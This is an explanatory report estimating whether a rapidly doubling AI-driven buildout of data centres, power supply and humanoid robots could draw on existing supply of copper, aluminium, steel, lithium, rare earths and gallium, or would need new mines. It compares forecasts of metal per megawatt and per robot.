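# Whether an AI-driven buildout needs new mines or can draw on existing metal supply

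## The question and the vocabulary of metal supply

Data centres, power lines, electric motors and robots contain large amounts of steel, aluminium and copper, and small amounts of scarcer metals such as lithium, neodymium and gallium. Nearly all of this metal originally came from mines, which are slow to open because a company has to find a deposit, obtain permits, raise money and build before it sells anything. Data centres and factories usually take less time to build. This difference is manageable when the economy grows by a few per cent a year, because mining companies have time to anticipate demand.

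Suppose, though, that AI systems could design machines, run factories and direct the robots that assemble more of both. Construction of data centres, their power supply and robots (the buildout) might then rise far above today's scale and keep doubling. Would the years it takes to open a mine limit its growth, or could builders get enough metal elsewhere until new mines opened? The answer may differ by metal, and it depends on how fast the buildout doubles.

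Ordinary growth already strains the supply of some metals. In *Copper in the Age of AI*, S&P Global warns that copper supply will have trouble keeping up with electrification unless the industry makes significant adjustments. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* that demand for the main energy minerals, which include copper, battery materials and rare earths, has recently grown by close to 10% a year. At that rate demand doubles in about seven years, but a buildout that ran on machine labour might double much sooner.

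### One tonne of copper, from ore to scrap

Most copper comes from sulphide ore, which typically contains less than 1% copper. A concentrator at the mine grinds the ore and floats the copper minerals off in a froth. This produces concentrate, a powder that is roughly a quarter to a third copper. Almost all the rest of the ore is left behind as waste, called tailings.

A smelter melts the concentrate, drives off the sulphur, separates the iron as slag and casts the copper into thick plates called anodes. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* reports that anodes from a smelter in Miami, Arizona, weigh about 390 kilograms each and are 99.8% copper. An electrolytic refinery dissolves the anodes and plates the copper out again as cathodes, which are more than 99.99% pure. Wire needs this purity because even small impurities reduce copper's conductivity.

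Oxide ore takes another route, which needs no smelter. Operators leach the copper out of the rock with sulphuric acid, concentrate it with a solvent and plate it onto cathodes. The copper diagram in *Global Trade Update* (2025), from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, shows both routes leading to copper cathodes.

A rod mill then melts the cathodes and casts rod, and a wire mill draws the rod into wire. Offcuts, known as new scrap, go back to be melted. The wire goes into a building, a transformer or a motor and may stay there for decades as part of the in-use stock, the metal now in use in buildings, grids, vehicles and machines. When the building is demolished or the equipment is discarded, the copper becomes old scrap if somebody collects it. In the USGS chapter *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) estimates that the United States recovered 760,000 tonnes of copper from new scrap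 in 2025 and only 160,000 tonnes from old. The old-scrap figure is more useful here because new scrap is metal that manufacturers had already bought, so recovering it prevents a loss but doesn't add to the total supply.

Mining and refining often take place in different countries. China mined 1.8 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and refined 14 million, nearly half of the 29 million refined worldwide. Chile mined 5.3 million and refined 1.7 million.

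A shortage can start at any of these stages, most obviously at the mine. Project Blue, a consultancy, lists losses of about 260,000 tonnes of copper at Grasberg in Indonesia, 155,000 at Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 30,000 at El Teniente in Chile, after disruptions in 2025. Together these come to about 2% of world mine production. Mine output still grew by about 1% that year and refined output by 4.2%, according to International Copper Study Group figures in JM Financial Services' *World Copper mine output up 1% in 2025, refined production gains 4.2%* (2026). Refined output grew faster partly because production from scrap rose by around 6% to nearly 5 million tonnes, according to Informist Media's *Global copper market surplus widens to 380 000 tn in 2025*.

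Smelter outages also reduce metal supply. Flanagan estimates that refined output in the United States fell about 9% in 2025 because of maintenance at both of the country's primary smelters, and Informist Media links a 16% fall in Chile's electrolytic production to a smelter shutdown. Leaching plants need acid, so a shortage can cut their output even when they have plenty of ore. The Middle East produces a quarter of the world's sulphur, the raw material for sulphuric acid, and half of the seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA reports that when conflict disrupted those exports, sulphur and acid prices rose and pushed up costs for metal producers thousands of kilometres away.

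Metal can also be in the wrong place. In 2025 US imports of refined copper nearly doubled, to 1.7 million tonnes, and US stocks rose from 123,000 to 450,000 tonnes. Uncertainty over tariffs helped push the New York price to a record. The world had a surplus of 380,000 tonnes that year, but the rise in US stocks equalled most of it, so buyers elsewhere could have faced a tighter market than the world balance implied.

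Rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar elements, show how a shortage can arise well after mining. Their main use by value is in permanent magnets, above all the neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets found in most compact electric motors. Producers must separate the elements into individual oxides, turn the oxides into metal, alloy the metal and press it into magnets. In 2024, according to the IEA, China mined 60% of the magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered permanent magnets. Its refining share has since slipped to 84%, according to *Weekly Review 32/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. After China imposed export controls in April 2025, some carmakers in other countries ran short of magnets and briefly shut plants. More ore would not have helped them, since they lacked the plants to turn it into magnets.

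The controls have also opened a gap between prices inside and outside China. On 30 June 2026 S&P Global assessed dysprosium oxide at $2,100 a kilogram in North America and $220 in China. Magnet makers add small amounts of dysprosium so that magnets keep their strength when hot. The gap was much smaller for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which was $120 in North America and $110 in China. These two light rare earths make up over a quarter of most NdFeB magnets.

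### Stocks and flows

A flow is an amount per year, such as the copper that mines produce or wire mills buy. A stock is an amount in place at a given moment, such as ore in the ground, cathodes in a warehouse or cable under a street. Builders need a flow, and they can draw on a stock only as fast as mines, scrap collectors and refineries turn it into usable metal.

The most commonly cited stock is reserves, the metal in the ground that companies can mine profitably now. Resources are the larger quantity that geologists know of or estimate. Flanagan's table puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, about 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate of 23 million tonnes a year. A USGS assessment put identified resources at 1.5 billion tonnes as of 2015 and undiscovered resources at 3.5 billion. New discoveries and higher prices enlarge reserves, so the 43-year figure doesn't predict when copper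 will run out. It also doesn't guarantee enough supply in the near term, because next year's output depends on the mines, concentrators and smelters that exist by then.

Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is a byproduct metal, which producers recover only while processing the ore of another metal. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than 1 million tonnes of gallium. World output in 2025 was 900 tonnes, from plants that could have made about 1,700. Next year's supply would change if the refineries that process bauxite had more recovery equipment, but not if geologists found twice as much gallium in bauxite.

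Reserve figures also vary for reasons unrelated to mining. In May 2026 the USGS corrected Brazil's rare-earth reserves from 21 million to 11 million tonnes (*Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026). The reduction equals about 26 years of world mine production, which Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, puts at 390,000 tonnes a year. Australia's copper reserves are 100 million tonnes in the main USGS table but 27 million under the stricter code that Australian mining companies follow.

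A flow can grow a great deal, given time. Lithium production outside the United States rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994 to about 290,000 in 2025, doubling about every five and a half years. It rose 31% in 2025 alone. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, attributes that increase partly to high prices between 2021 and early 2023, so some of the new metal arrived two years or more after the high prices that prompted it.

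### World output of eight metals

The totals below do not all measure the same thing. Tuck (2026), in *Iron and Steel*, estimates raw steel, which includes a good deal of melted scrap. The world made 1.9 billion tonnes of steel in 2025 but only 1.3 billion tonnes of pig iron, which blast furnaces make from ore. The steel figure is an early, rounded estimate. The World Steel Association later counted 1.804 billion tonnes in the 70 countries that report to it, according to American Machinist's *Global Steel Output Down for Fourth Straight Year* (2026). For aluminium, Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*, gives the output of primary smelters, which excludes recycled metal. For silver, Hartingh (2026), in *Silver*, gives mine production of 26,000 tonnes and consumption of 35,700 tonnes, so scrap and existing stocks had to cover the difference. The last column divides each total by a world population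 of about 8.2 billion.

| Metal | World output in 2025 (tonnes) | What the figure counts | Per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1,900,000,000 | Raw steel, including recycled metal | 230 kg | Tuck |
| Aluminium | 74,000,000 | Primary smelter output | 9 kg | Merrill |
| Copper | 29,000,000 | Refined output, including some recycled metal | 3.5 kg | Flanagan |
| Lithium | 290,000 | Mine production outside the United States | 35 g | Jaskula |
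| NdPr (neodymium and praseodymium) | No separate figure | Part of 390,000 tonnes of mixed rare-earth oxides | Part of 48 g | Johnston |
| Dysprosium | No separate figure | A small part of the same 390,000 tonnes | Part of 48 g | Johnston |
| Silver | 26,000 | Mine production | 3 g | Hartingh |
| Gallium | 900 | Low-purity primary metal | 0.1 g | Schnebele |

The two gaps matter because motors need these metals. The USGS reports world rare-earth output as one total, and Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), the chapter that covers dysprosium, refers readers back to it. That total greatly overstates what magnet makers can use, since much of any rare-earth ore is cerium and lanthanum, which are abundant and cheap. SMM's *US MP to Launch Dysprosium & Terbium Output by Mid-2026* (2025) reports that the American producer MP Materials planned to make just over 200 tonnes a year of dysprosium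 and terbium, a heavy rare earth with the same role in magnets. That would be enough for 10,000 tonnes of magnets, or about 20 kilograms per tonne. If a couple of hundred tonnes can support a factory of that size, dysprosium probably belongs nearer to gallium than to lithium in the table.

The largest figure in the table is about two million times the smallest. An extra 10,000 tonnes a year would be 0.03% of the world's refined copper output, 38% of its mined silver output, and eleven times its gallium output. A claim that the buildout needs "a lot of metal" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which metal.

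Headroom is the share of a metal's annual supply that the buildout could take without new mines. Let *s* be the share it takes today, *h* the headroom and *T* the doubling time, the time in which the buildout's annual demand doubles. If total supply stays flat, the buildout uses up the headroom after

*t* = *T* × log₂(*h* / *s*)

years. Take an invented case in which the buildout uses 1% of a metal and could take 20%. With a doubling time of three years the headroom lasts about 13 years, and with a doubling time of one year it lasts a little over four. Raising the headroom from 20% to 40% buys exactly one more doubling time, so the same extra metal is worth three years in the slow case and one in the fast. Growth in supply from existing mines would stretch these periods somewhat. The number to set beside *t* is the lead time of a new mine or refinery, the years from a stated starting point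 to first production.

Five sources other than a new mine could provide the headroom. Other buyers can give up metal, because the buildout outbids them or because a government orders it. Scrap supplies metal from factory offcuts and discarded products. Governments, exchanges and companies can release refined metal from stockpiles at once, though the 450,000 tonnes of refined copper in US stocks at the end of 2025 equalled only about six days of world output. Manufacturers can replace a scarce metal with a more plentiful material, as when cable makers use aluminium instead of copper. Processing plants could also extract the metal left in material already dug, such as old tailings and waste from metal refineries.

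## How much metal data centres and their power supply need

The formula for how long headroom lasts starts from the share of a metal's supply that the buildout takes today. Forecasts of data centres' share of world copper demand this decade range from under 1% to about 4%. Forecasters disagree about how much copper a data centre contains, and some also count the power lines and power plants that supply it.

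### From the grid connection to the chip

Most large data centres connect directly to the high-voltage transmission grid. Overhead lines are mainly aluminium, which is cheaper and lighter than copper, but utilities prefer copper for underground cables. S&P Global estimates that a kilometre of underground transmission cable contains 19.5 tonnes of copper. Transformers then lower the voltage for the site. They have copper or aluminium windings around a core of electrical steel, which is easy to magnetise. According to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, copper and aluminium account for about half the cost of a transformer and the steel for about a fifth.

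Medium-voltage cables carry power across the site to switchgear, the equipment that connects and isolates circuits. Batteries and diesel generators provide backup power if the grid fails, and if the batteries are lithium-ion, the site also needs lithium. Inside the halls, cables and busbars (solid metal bars that carry large currents) take the power to racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Most of these conductors are copper because aluminium has only about 60% of copper's conductivity. An aluminium conductor has to be thicker to carry the same current, and server halls have little spare room.

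In today's AI racks, power supplies convert alternating current into direct current at 54 volts, and copper busbars carry it to trays of processors. The processors and memory are silicon. Some high-efficiency power converters contain gallium, while hard drives and cooling fans contain rare-earth magnets. The IEA also lists germanium, indium, tantalum, tungsten, tin and silver among the minor metals that high-tech industries depend on.

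Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so cooling needs a lot of metal too. Pumps with copper windings push liquid through cold plates, which sit on the processors and also contain a good deal of copper. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimates that cooling systems account for about 55% of the aluminium inside a data centre, and racks and enclosures for about 25%. The building itself is made of steel and concrete.

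The World Economic Forum (2025) estimates that each added megawatt requires tens of tonnes of minerals. Reuters columnist Andy Home, in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, gives the Forum's figure as 60 to 70 tonnes. That total probably excludes concrete and structural steel, and copper would make up around half of it.

### Copper per megawatt

S&P Global estimates that the average cryptocurrency-mining site contains 21 tonnes of copper per megawatt and that an AI training centre in China contains 47. Most other data centres fall between 30 and 40. Its analysts added up the copper in the components of each type of site, drawing partly on interviews with industry specialists, so the figures are engineering estimates rather than measurements of finished buildings. Mining companies including BHP, Freeport-McMoRan and Rio Tinto supported the study, as did Google. S&P Global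 describes the analysis as independent, but most of its supporters would benefit if people believed copper will be scarce.

These figures are high partly because they include backup equipment. A site that needs four transformers to run has five under an N+1 arrangement and eight under 2N, so the copper in its transformers rises by a quarter or doubles. The figure for cryptocurrency sites is probably low because they install less backup, since an hour's outage costs them only an hour's income. Builders who ran short of copper could use less of it by installing less backup and accepting more outages.

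A lower figure, 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, comes from Microsoft's data centre in Chicago. Fastmarkets, a price-reporting agency, attributes it to "industry pundits", who estimated in 2009 that Microsoft had used 2,177 tonnes of copper there. That total is an outside estimate despite its precision. Together, the two figures imply a site of about 80 megawatts. Canadian Mining Journal also gives 27 tonnes per megawatt as an average for AI data centres, attributing it to the research firm BloombergNEF. This repetition isn't strong evidence, because the two may agree by chance or the later number may derive from the earlier one.

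Other estimates range more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* cites analysts who put traditional data centres at 10 to 15 tonnes of copper per megawatt and AI data centres at 25 to 30. It also cites 66 tonnes from Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, but that figure covers a longer life cycle and includes refits, so a builder doesn't need all of that copper at the start.

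A data centre's power in megawatts may refer to the computing equipment alone or to everything the site draws, including cooling. In the largest operators' data centres, the whole-site figure can be 10 to 30% higher, so the same building can have two figures for metal per megawatt.

Figures per site are even harder to use. The Copper Development Association, an industry body, says a conventional data centre uses 5,000 to 15,000 tons of copper and a very large AI one up to 50,000. At 27 tonnes per megawatt, even 5,000 tonnes would be enough for a site of about 185 megawatts, far larger than most conventional data centres.

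### The half-million-ton gigawatt

The most striking copper figure of 2025 was 2,500 times too high. It appeared in an article by NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI processors, in favour of distributing power at 800 volts. NVIDIA calculated that a one-megawatt rack supplied at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and that the rack busbars in a one-gigawatt data centre could therefore need half a million tons. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so the correct figure is 200,000 kilograms, or 200 tonnes.

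There was reason to doubt the figure of half a million tonnes, because it meant that one part of one data centre would need nearly 2% of the copper the world uses in a year. It also works out at 500 tonnes per megawatt, more than ten times S&P Global's highest estimate for an entire site. But AIwire (2025), a trade site, reprinted the article with the error, and Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* says the figure attracted press attention before anyone noticed the mistake.

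Readers on NVIDIA's developer forum did the multiplication and asked where the number came from. One suggested the writer had meant pounds. This is the most likely explanation, because 200 tonnes is about 440,000 pounds, which rounds up to half a million. NVIDIA has since changed the sentence to 200,000 kilograms, but AIwire's copy still had the old figure in June 2026.

At the corrected figure of 0.2 tonnes per megawatt, rack busbars contain about half of 1% of the copper in a site that uses 40 tonnes per megawatt. Most of the copper must be in the transformers, switchgear, cables and cooling equipment. Higher voltages and optical fibre could also reduce some of that, but S&P Global expects the switch to fibre between racks to save only 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt.

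### Why the annual totals differ

S&P Global estimates that data centres used 1.1 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and forecasts 2.5 million in 2040. According to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026), the bank Morgan Stanley expects data centres to use 740,000 tonnes in 2026 and close to 1 million in 2027. The Oregon Group reports an IEA forecast of 512,000 tonnes in 2030, and Fastmarkets reports a forecast of 330,000 to 420,000 tonnes from the bank Macquarie. The table compares each figure with world copper demand of 28 million tonnes in 2025.

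| Forecaster and year | Copper (tonnes a year) | Share of 28 million tonnes | Includes grid lines? | Includes power plants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, 2025 | 1,100,000 | 3.9% | Yes | Renewables |
| S&P Global, 2040 | 2,500,000 | 8.9% | Yes | Renewables |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | 740,000 | 2.6% | Unclear | Unclear |
| IEA, 2030 | 512,000 | 1.8% | Probably not | Probably not |
| Macquarie, 2030 | 330,000–420,000 | 1.2–1.5% | Probably not | Probably not |

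S&P Global's totals are the largest partly because they include the power supply. Of the 2.5 million tonnes of copper in 2040, renewable generation accounts for 0.5 million and grid lines for another 0.5 million, which leaves 1.5 million for the data centres. The analysts subtracted the power-supply copper from their forecasts for grids and renewables to avoid counting it twice. They seem to have put new gas and coal plants in a separate category, so the total would omit the copper used in those plants.

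The IEA's forecast appears to be narrower, since *Energy and AI* (2025) discusses these minerals as inputs to building data centres and treats the electricity grid separately. SMM doesn't specify what Morgan Stanley's forecast of 740,000 tonnes covers, but gives its share of total demand as 2.1%, which implies a total of about 35 million tonnes. That is well above the 28 million in the table and may include scrap that manufacturers melt down directly.

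The boundary matters even more in Wood Mackenzie's estimates. Tom's Hardware reports that the firm expects about 700,000 tonnes of copper to go into data centres between late 2025 and 2030. That figure covers the whole period, so it isn't directly comparable with the annual figures in the table; it averages roughly 140,000 tonnes a year. Peter Schmitz, the firm's director of copper research, says new transmission and distribution lines for those sites could take as much as 5 million tonnes more. In a separate forecast, Wood Mackenzie expects AI to lift copper demand for grid infrastructure alone to 1.1 million tonnes a year by 2030.

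Wood Mackenzie attributes far more copper to power lines than to data centre buildings, while S&P Global does the reverse. They may differ only in how they allocate the grid's copper. S&P Global assigns data centres a share in proportion to the electricity they use. Another analyst could attribute an entire new line to the data centre that prompted it, even if the line also serves a city. Schmitz points out that many sites will be close to existing industry or power plants and may not need long new connections.

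Differences in copper use per megawatt explain much of the remaining gap. Macquarie assumes that data-centre capacity will grow from 77 gigawatts in 2023 to 334 in 2030, or about 37 gigawatts a year. If its copper forecast is for a single year, it implies only about 10 tonnes per megawatt. S&P Global expects slightly slower growth, of up to 30 gigawatts a year through 2030, but assumes three or four times as much copper per megawatt.

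The pace of construction is also uncertain, and forecasters disagree about how much capacity already exists. S&P Global counts 100 gigawatts in 2022, whereas the World Economic Forum expects the world to pass 100 gigawatts only by 2030, from a little over half that today. S&P Global also assumes that power will be available wherever companies want to build, but the IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity planned for construction by 2030. The Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) suggests that delays are already common. S&P Global gives a range of 1.7 to 2.7 million tonnes for 2040 to allow for slower or faster growth, but the real uncertainty is wider because it holds copper intensity constant across that range.

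### The IEA's shares for four minerals

Copper isn't the metal for which data centres matter most. The Oregon Group reproduces these shares from the IEA:

| Mineral | Data-centre demand in 2030, divided by total demand from all uses in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Copper | 2% |
| Silicon | 2% |
| Rare earths | 3% |
| Gallium | 11% |

The percentages compare data centres' projected demand in 2030 with total demand in 2024. Data centres' actual share of gallium sales in 2030 may differ from the 11% given here, because total demand will probably have changed by then. On S&P Global's growth path, copper demand would reach about 32 million tonnes in 2030, which would make the IEA's 512,000 tonnes 1.6% of the total. The 2024 total is still convenient for estimating headroom, since it is close to what existing mines and refineries already supply.

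If data-centre demand kept doubling from its 2030 level and designs stayed the same, it would equal all of 2024's gallium demand after a little over three doublings and all of 2024's copper demand after nearly six. Home also considers gallium and germanium likelier bottlenecks than copper, though he is mainly concerned about China's export restrictions.

### Thirty, a hundred and a thousand gigawatts a year

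We can estimate copper demand by applying 40 tonnes per megawatt, the top of S&P Global's usual range, to three rates of construction. The first, 30 gigawatts a year, is roughly what S&P Global expects this decade. The last, 1,000 gigawatts a year, is nearly twice the total capacity it expects the world to have in 2040.

The power plants need copper too. S&P Global estimates 3.3 tonnes per megawatt of capacity for fossil-fuel plants and 2.2 for solar. But a data centre runs day and night, while solar panels might average a fifth of their rated output over the year. Matching each megawatt of data centre demand over the year would then take five megawatts of panels, containing 11 tonnes of copper.

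| Data centres built per year | Copper in the data centres | Share of 28 million tonnes | Total with fossil-fuel plants | Total with solar, before batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | 1.2 million tonnes | 4% | 1.3 million tonnes | 1.5 million tonnes |
| 100 GW | 4 million tonnes | 14% | 4.3 million tonnes | 5.1 million tonnes |
| 1,000 GW | 40 million tonnes | 143% | 43 million tonnes | 51 million tonnes |

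Batteries could add as much copper as the panels. S&P Global's forecast for 2040 implies about 3 tonnes of copper per megawatt of battery capacity, and a site that ran on solar alone would need several megawatts of batteries for each megawatt of load. In the same forecast, grid lines add a third as much copper as the data centres themselves contain. Developers in a hurry might avoid some of these lines by putting power plants next to the data centres. According to Home, a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while the average wait for a grid connection in the United States was four years between 2018 and 2023.

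At a buildout of 30 gigawatts a year, the extra copper demand is noticeable but modest. At 100 gigawatts, it exceeds half of what Chile's mines produce in a year, and at 1,000, the data centres alone would need more copper than the whole world now uses. Growing from 30 to 1,000 gigawatts a year takes about five doublings, which would take about 15 years if the buildout doubled every three years, or about five if it doubled every year.

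Using less metal per megawatt would delay the problem without removing it. At 27 tonnes per megawatt, 1,000 gigawatts would need 27 million tonnes, almost all of today's demand. At the 10 tonnes per megawatt that Macquarie's forecast implies, it would need 10 million tonnes, or 36% of today's demand. Needing 10 tonnes per megawatt instead of 40 would delay any given level of metal demand by the time it takes capacity to double twice.

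### Steel, cement and aluminium

Ordinary data-centre construction takes only a small share of world steel output, which was 1.9 billion tonnes in 2025. To use 1% of that, or 19 million tonnes, 30 gigawatts of data centres would have to contain over 630 tonnes of steel per megawatt, about 16 times the weight of their copper. Cement output is larger, at roughly 4 billion tonnes a year, and 30 gigawatts would use 1% of it only at more than 1,300 tonnes per megawatt.

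At 1,000 gigawatts a year, the demand for steel would no longer be negligible. If each megawatt needed 200 tonnes, an invented figure five times the weight of its copper, the total would be 200 million tonnes a year, about 11% of world output. That would divert a lot of steel from other construction, but it is a far smaller share than for copper, where the same buildout would take 143% of world output.

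Aluminium falls in between. Wood Mackenzie expects data centres' use of aluminium to peak at 0.6 to 0.9 million tonnes a year, about 1% of the 74 million tonnes that primary smelters made in 2025. It expects use to fall by 2 to 3% a year after that as designs become more efficient. This forecast assumes that construction doesn't keep doubling. If the peak corresponds to about 30 gigawatts of new capacity a year, each megawatt contains 20 to 30 tonnes of aluminium. A thousand gigawatts would then need 20 to 30 million tonnes, or 27 to 41% of one year's primary output, not counting overhead lines, solar panel frames or any aluminium that replaces copper.

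## How much metal robots need

A humanoid robot contains only a few kilograms of copper, so robots would use much less copper than data centres unless factories built hundreds of millions of them a year. But their motors contain strong permanent magnets made with metals far scarcer than copper. Building ten million robots a year would use about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) that the world now buys, but less than 0.3% of the copper.

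### What a humanoid robot contains

S&P Global estimates that a typical humanoid robot weighs about 60 kilograms. Frank Nikolic of CRU, a consultancy, gives a range of 50 to 90 kilograms. The table uses Nikolic's figure for aluminium and S&P Global's breakdown of the copper.

| Part | Main metals | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 17–25 kg of aluminium, some steel | Little |
| Motors and actuators | Copper, steel, magnets | 2.0–3.5 kg |
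| Wiring and connectors | Copper | 1.0–2.0 kg |
| Battery | Lithium, copper, often nickel and cobalt | 0.5–1.5 kg |
| Sensors and semiconductors | Copper, silicon, traces of minor metals | 0.5–1.0 kg |
| Whole robot | | 4–8 kg |

Nearly half the copper is in the motors, which contain coils of copper wire. The average humanoid has about 36 motors, roughly one for each direction in which a joint can move, according to *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* by Adamas Intelligence, a research firm that covers rare earths and battery metals.

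A robot's battery is small compared with an electric vehicle's. Adamas puts the capacity of the pack in Tesla's Optimus robot at 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for about eight hours of mixed work. Nikolic estimates 4 to 8 kilograms of lithium, nickel and cobalt per robot, which looks high because the whole pack probably weighs 10 to 15 kilograms. That estimate may be more accurate for robots that work around the clock, because their owners would want spare packs. The latest Atlas robot from Boston Dynamics runs for two to four hours and then changes its own battery in three minutes.

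Most estimates put 2 to 4.5 kilograms of NdFeB magnets in a humanoid robot. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kilograms, and SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026) gives 2.55. Robot makers publish few details of their motors, so the estimates may agree partly because analysts use the same sources. Much of the range comes from differences in gearing. A small, fast motor can move a heavy arm through high-ratio gears, but a robot with little gearing needs larger motors with bigger magnets. Western companies tend to use high-ratio gears, while Chinese companies, which can buy magnets cheaply, tend to use larger motors with little gearing.

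### Strong magnets and hot motors

An electric motor turns because current in its coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against the field of its magnets. With weaker magnets, the motor has to be larger or carry more current to produce the same torque (turning force). A larger motor is heavier, which is a particular problem in a robot because the shoulder motor has to lift the motors in the elbow, wrist and hand. More current heats the coils, and the heat rises with the square of the current. The motors draw current and heat up even when the robot is holding a box still and doing no mechanical work.

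NdFeB magnets are the strongest on the market. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) puts their energy product, the usual measure of a magnet's strength, at 199 to 414 kilojoules per cubic metre. Ferrite, the cheap ceramic used in refrigerator magnets, typically has less than 40. Motors with ferrite magnets or no magnets exist, but they are heavier or run hotter.

Heat makes an NdFeB magnet easier to demagnetise. If the magnet gets hot enough, the field from the motor's own coils can weaken it permanently. Magnet makers prevent this by replacing some of the NdPr with dysprosium or terbium, which makes the magnet slightly weaker but much harder to demagnetise. One kilogram of terbium can replace 2.5 kilograms of dysprosium, but it costs more than four times as much, so manufacturers reserve it for motors that need both high torque and high heat resistance.

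Manufacturers grade magnets by the heat they can withstand, from lowest to highest as N, M, H, SH, UH, EH and AH. The grade greatly affects how much dysprosium a robot needs but hardly affects how much NdPr it needs.

### Alden's estimate for one robot

Emerson Alden (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, estimates the rare earths in one humanoid robot and shows the calculation. Alden starts from the range of 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnet. The estimate also depends on the magnets' grade, which robot makers don't disclose, so Alden infers it from motors that the manufacturer Kollmorgen sells for robot joints and other uses. The coils in these motors can reach 155°C, and the magnets stay somewhat cooler. H-grade magnets can withstand 120°C and SH-grade magnets 150°C, so Alden assumes an even split between the two.

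A 2022 report by the US Department of Energy gives the composition of each grade. Alden halves the report's dysprosium figures because many manufacturers now use grain-boundary diffusion, which concentrates the dysprosium at the surfaces of the magnet's crystals, where demagnetisation tends to begin. Alden replaces the removed dysprosium with an equal weight of NdPr.

| Grams per kilogram of magnet | H grade | SH grade | Average |
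|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, Department of Energy | 28 | 42 | 35 |
| Dysprosium, halved | 14 | 21 | 17.5 |
| NdPr, Department of Energy | 272 | 258 | 265 |
| NdPr, with the weight made up | 286 | 279 | 282.5 |

Two kilograms of the average magnet contain 0.57 kilograms of NdPr metal and 35 grams of dysprosium metal, while 4.5 kilograms contain 1.3 kilograms and 79 grams of the same metals. The dysprosium content looks plausible because it is close to the 20 grams of heavy rare earths per kilogram of magnet implied by MP Materials' production plans.

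The choice of grade matters most for dysprosium. Alden calculates that moving the average up or down one grade would change the heavy rare earths by up to 50%, whereas in the table, moving from H to SH reduces the NdPr by only 2 to 5%. If robots needed the grades used in electric cars, their dysprosium would rise 2.8-fold, to about 100 to 220 grams. The assumption that manufacturers use grain-boundary diffusion is just as important, because without it the same grade would need twice as much dysprosium.

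Future robots may also have more motors. Adamas Intelligence, in *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand*, counts 56 degrees of freedom (independent movements) in the new Atlas, compared with an average of 30 to 40, and expects the number to approach the 78 it gives for human joints. The extra motors would probably not double a robot's magnet weight, because many would be small ones in the hands, which Alden says account for only a modest share of that weight.

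### Oxide and metal

Refineries sell NdPr mainly as oxide, but magnets contain it as metal. Making a tonne of metal takes about 1.17 tonnes of oxide, because part of the oxide's weight is oxygen. Confusing the two weights causes an error of about a sixth.

Alden compares the metal the robots need with world sales of 87,000 tonnes of NdPr in 2024, a figure from the IEA. S&P Global puts world use in 2025 at 108,000 tonnes of oxide, or about 92,000 tonnes of metal. If Alden's figure is also for metal, the two agree well, because the gap between them is about 6%, the yearly growth in demand that S&P Global expects.

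Another of Alden's comparisons probably does mix oxide and metal. Alden uses company reports to put NdPr refining outside China at 7.8 million kilograms a year, and says this is enough for 8.7 million robots. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is almost the same, at 8,000 tonnes, but it measures oxide. If Alden's figure is also for oxide, it contains about 6,700 tonnes of metal, enough for 7.3 million robots at an average of 0.92 kilograms each. This assumes that no other industry outside China buys any.

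### American demand and world demand

By Alden's figures, building 1 million robots a year would take 570 to 1,300 tonnes of NdPr metal, or about 670 to 1,500 tonnes of oxide. That would be a much larger share of one country's use than of the world's.

S&P Global expects the world to use 128,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2028, including 14,000 tonnes in the United States. The US figure counts the metal in finished products, wherever their magnets were made. A million robots would take 5 to 11% of US use that year, or about 1% of world use. Ten million would take between half and slightly more than all of US use, or 5 to 12% of world use.

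The size of US demand for NdPr depends heavily on how analysts define it, because most of the NdPr that Americans use arrives inside imported magnets and products. China accounts for about 86% of NdPr use if analysts count it where manufacturers first use it, but 62% if they count it where people buy the finished goods.

If robot makers can buy magnets from anywhere, the world total is the relevant comparison. If China restricts exports, companies elsewhere will have to rely on a much smaller supply, and they could run out of dysprosium before NdPr. MP Materials plans to produce just over 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. That would be enough for roughly 3.5 million average robots a year if it were all dysprosium and robot makers bought all of it.

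### From a million robots a year to a billion

The next table assumes that every robot has the same design and that world supply stays at its 2024 or 2025 level. For world copper supply, it uses the same figure as for data centres earlier, 28 million tonnes. The lithium figures are the least certain because they are derived from a 2024 Adamas calculation that 10 billion robots would need 14 times the world's annual lithium supply. World output was then about 220,000 tonnes, which implies 0.3 kilograms for each robot with one battery pack.

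| | Copper | Lithium | NdPr (metal) | Dysprosium (metal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed per robot | 4–8 kg | about 0.3 kg | 0.57–1.3 kg | 35–79 g |
| World supply per year | 28,000,000 tonnes | 290,000 tonnes | 87,000 tonnes | 2,700 tonnes |
| **Share taken by:** | | | | |
| 1 million robots a year | 0.01–0.03% | 0.1% | 0.7–1.5% | 1.3–2.9% |
| 10 million | 0.1–0.3% | 1% | 7–15% | 13–29% |
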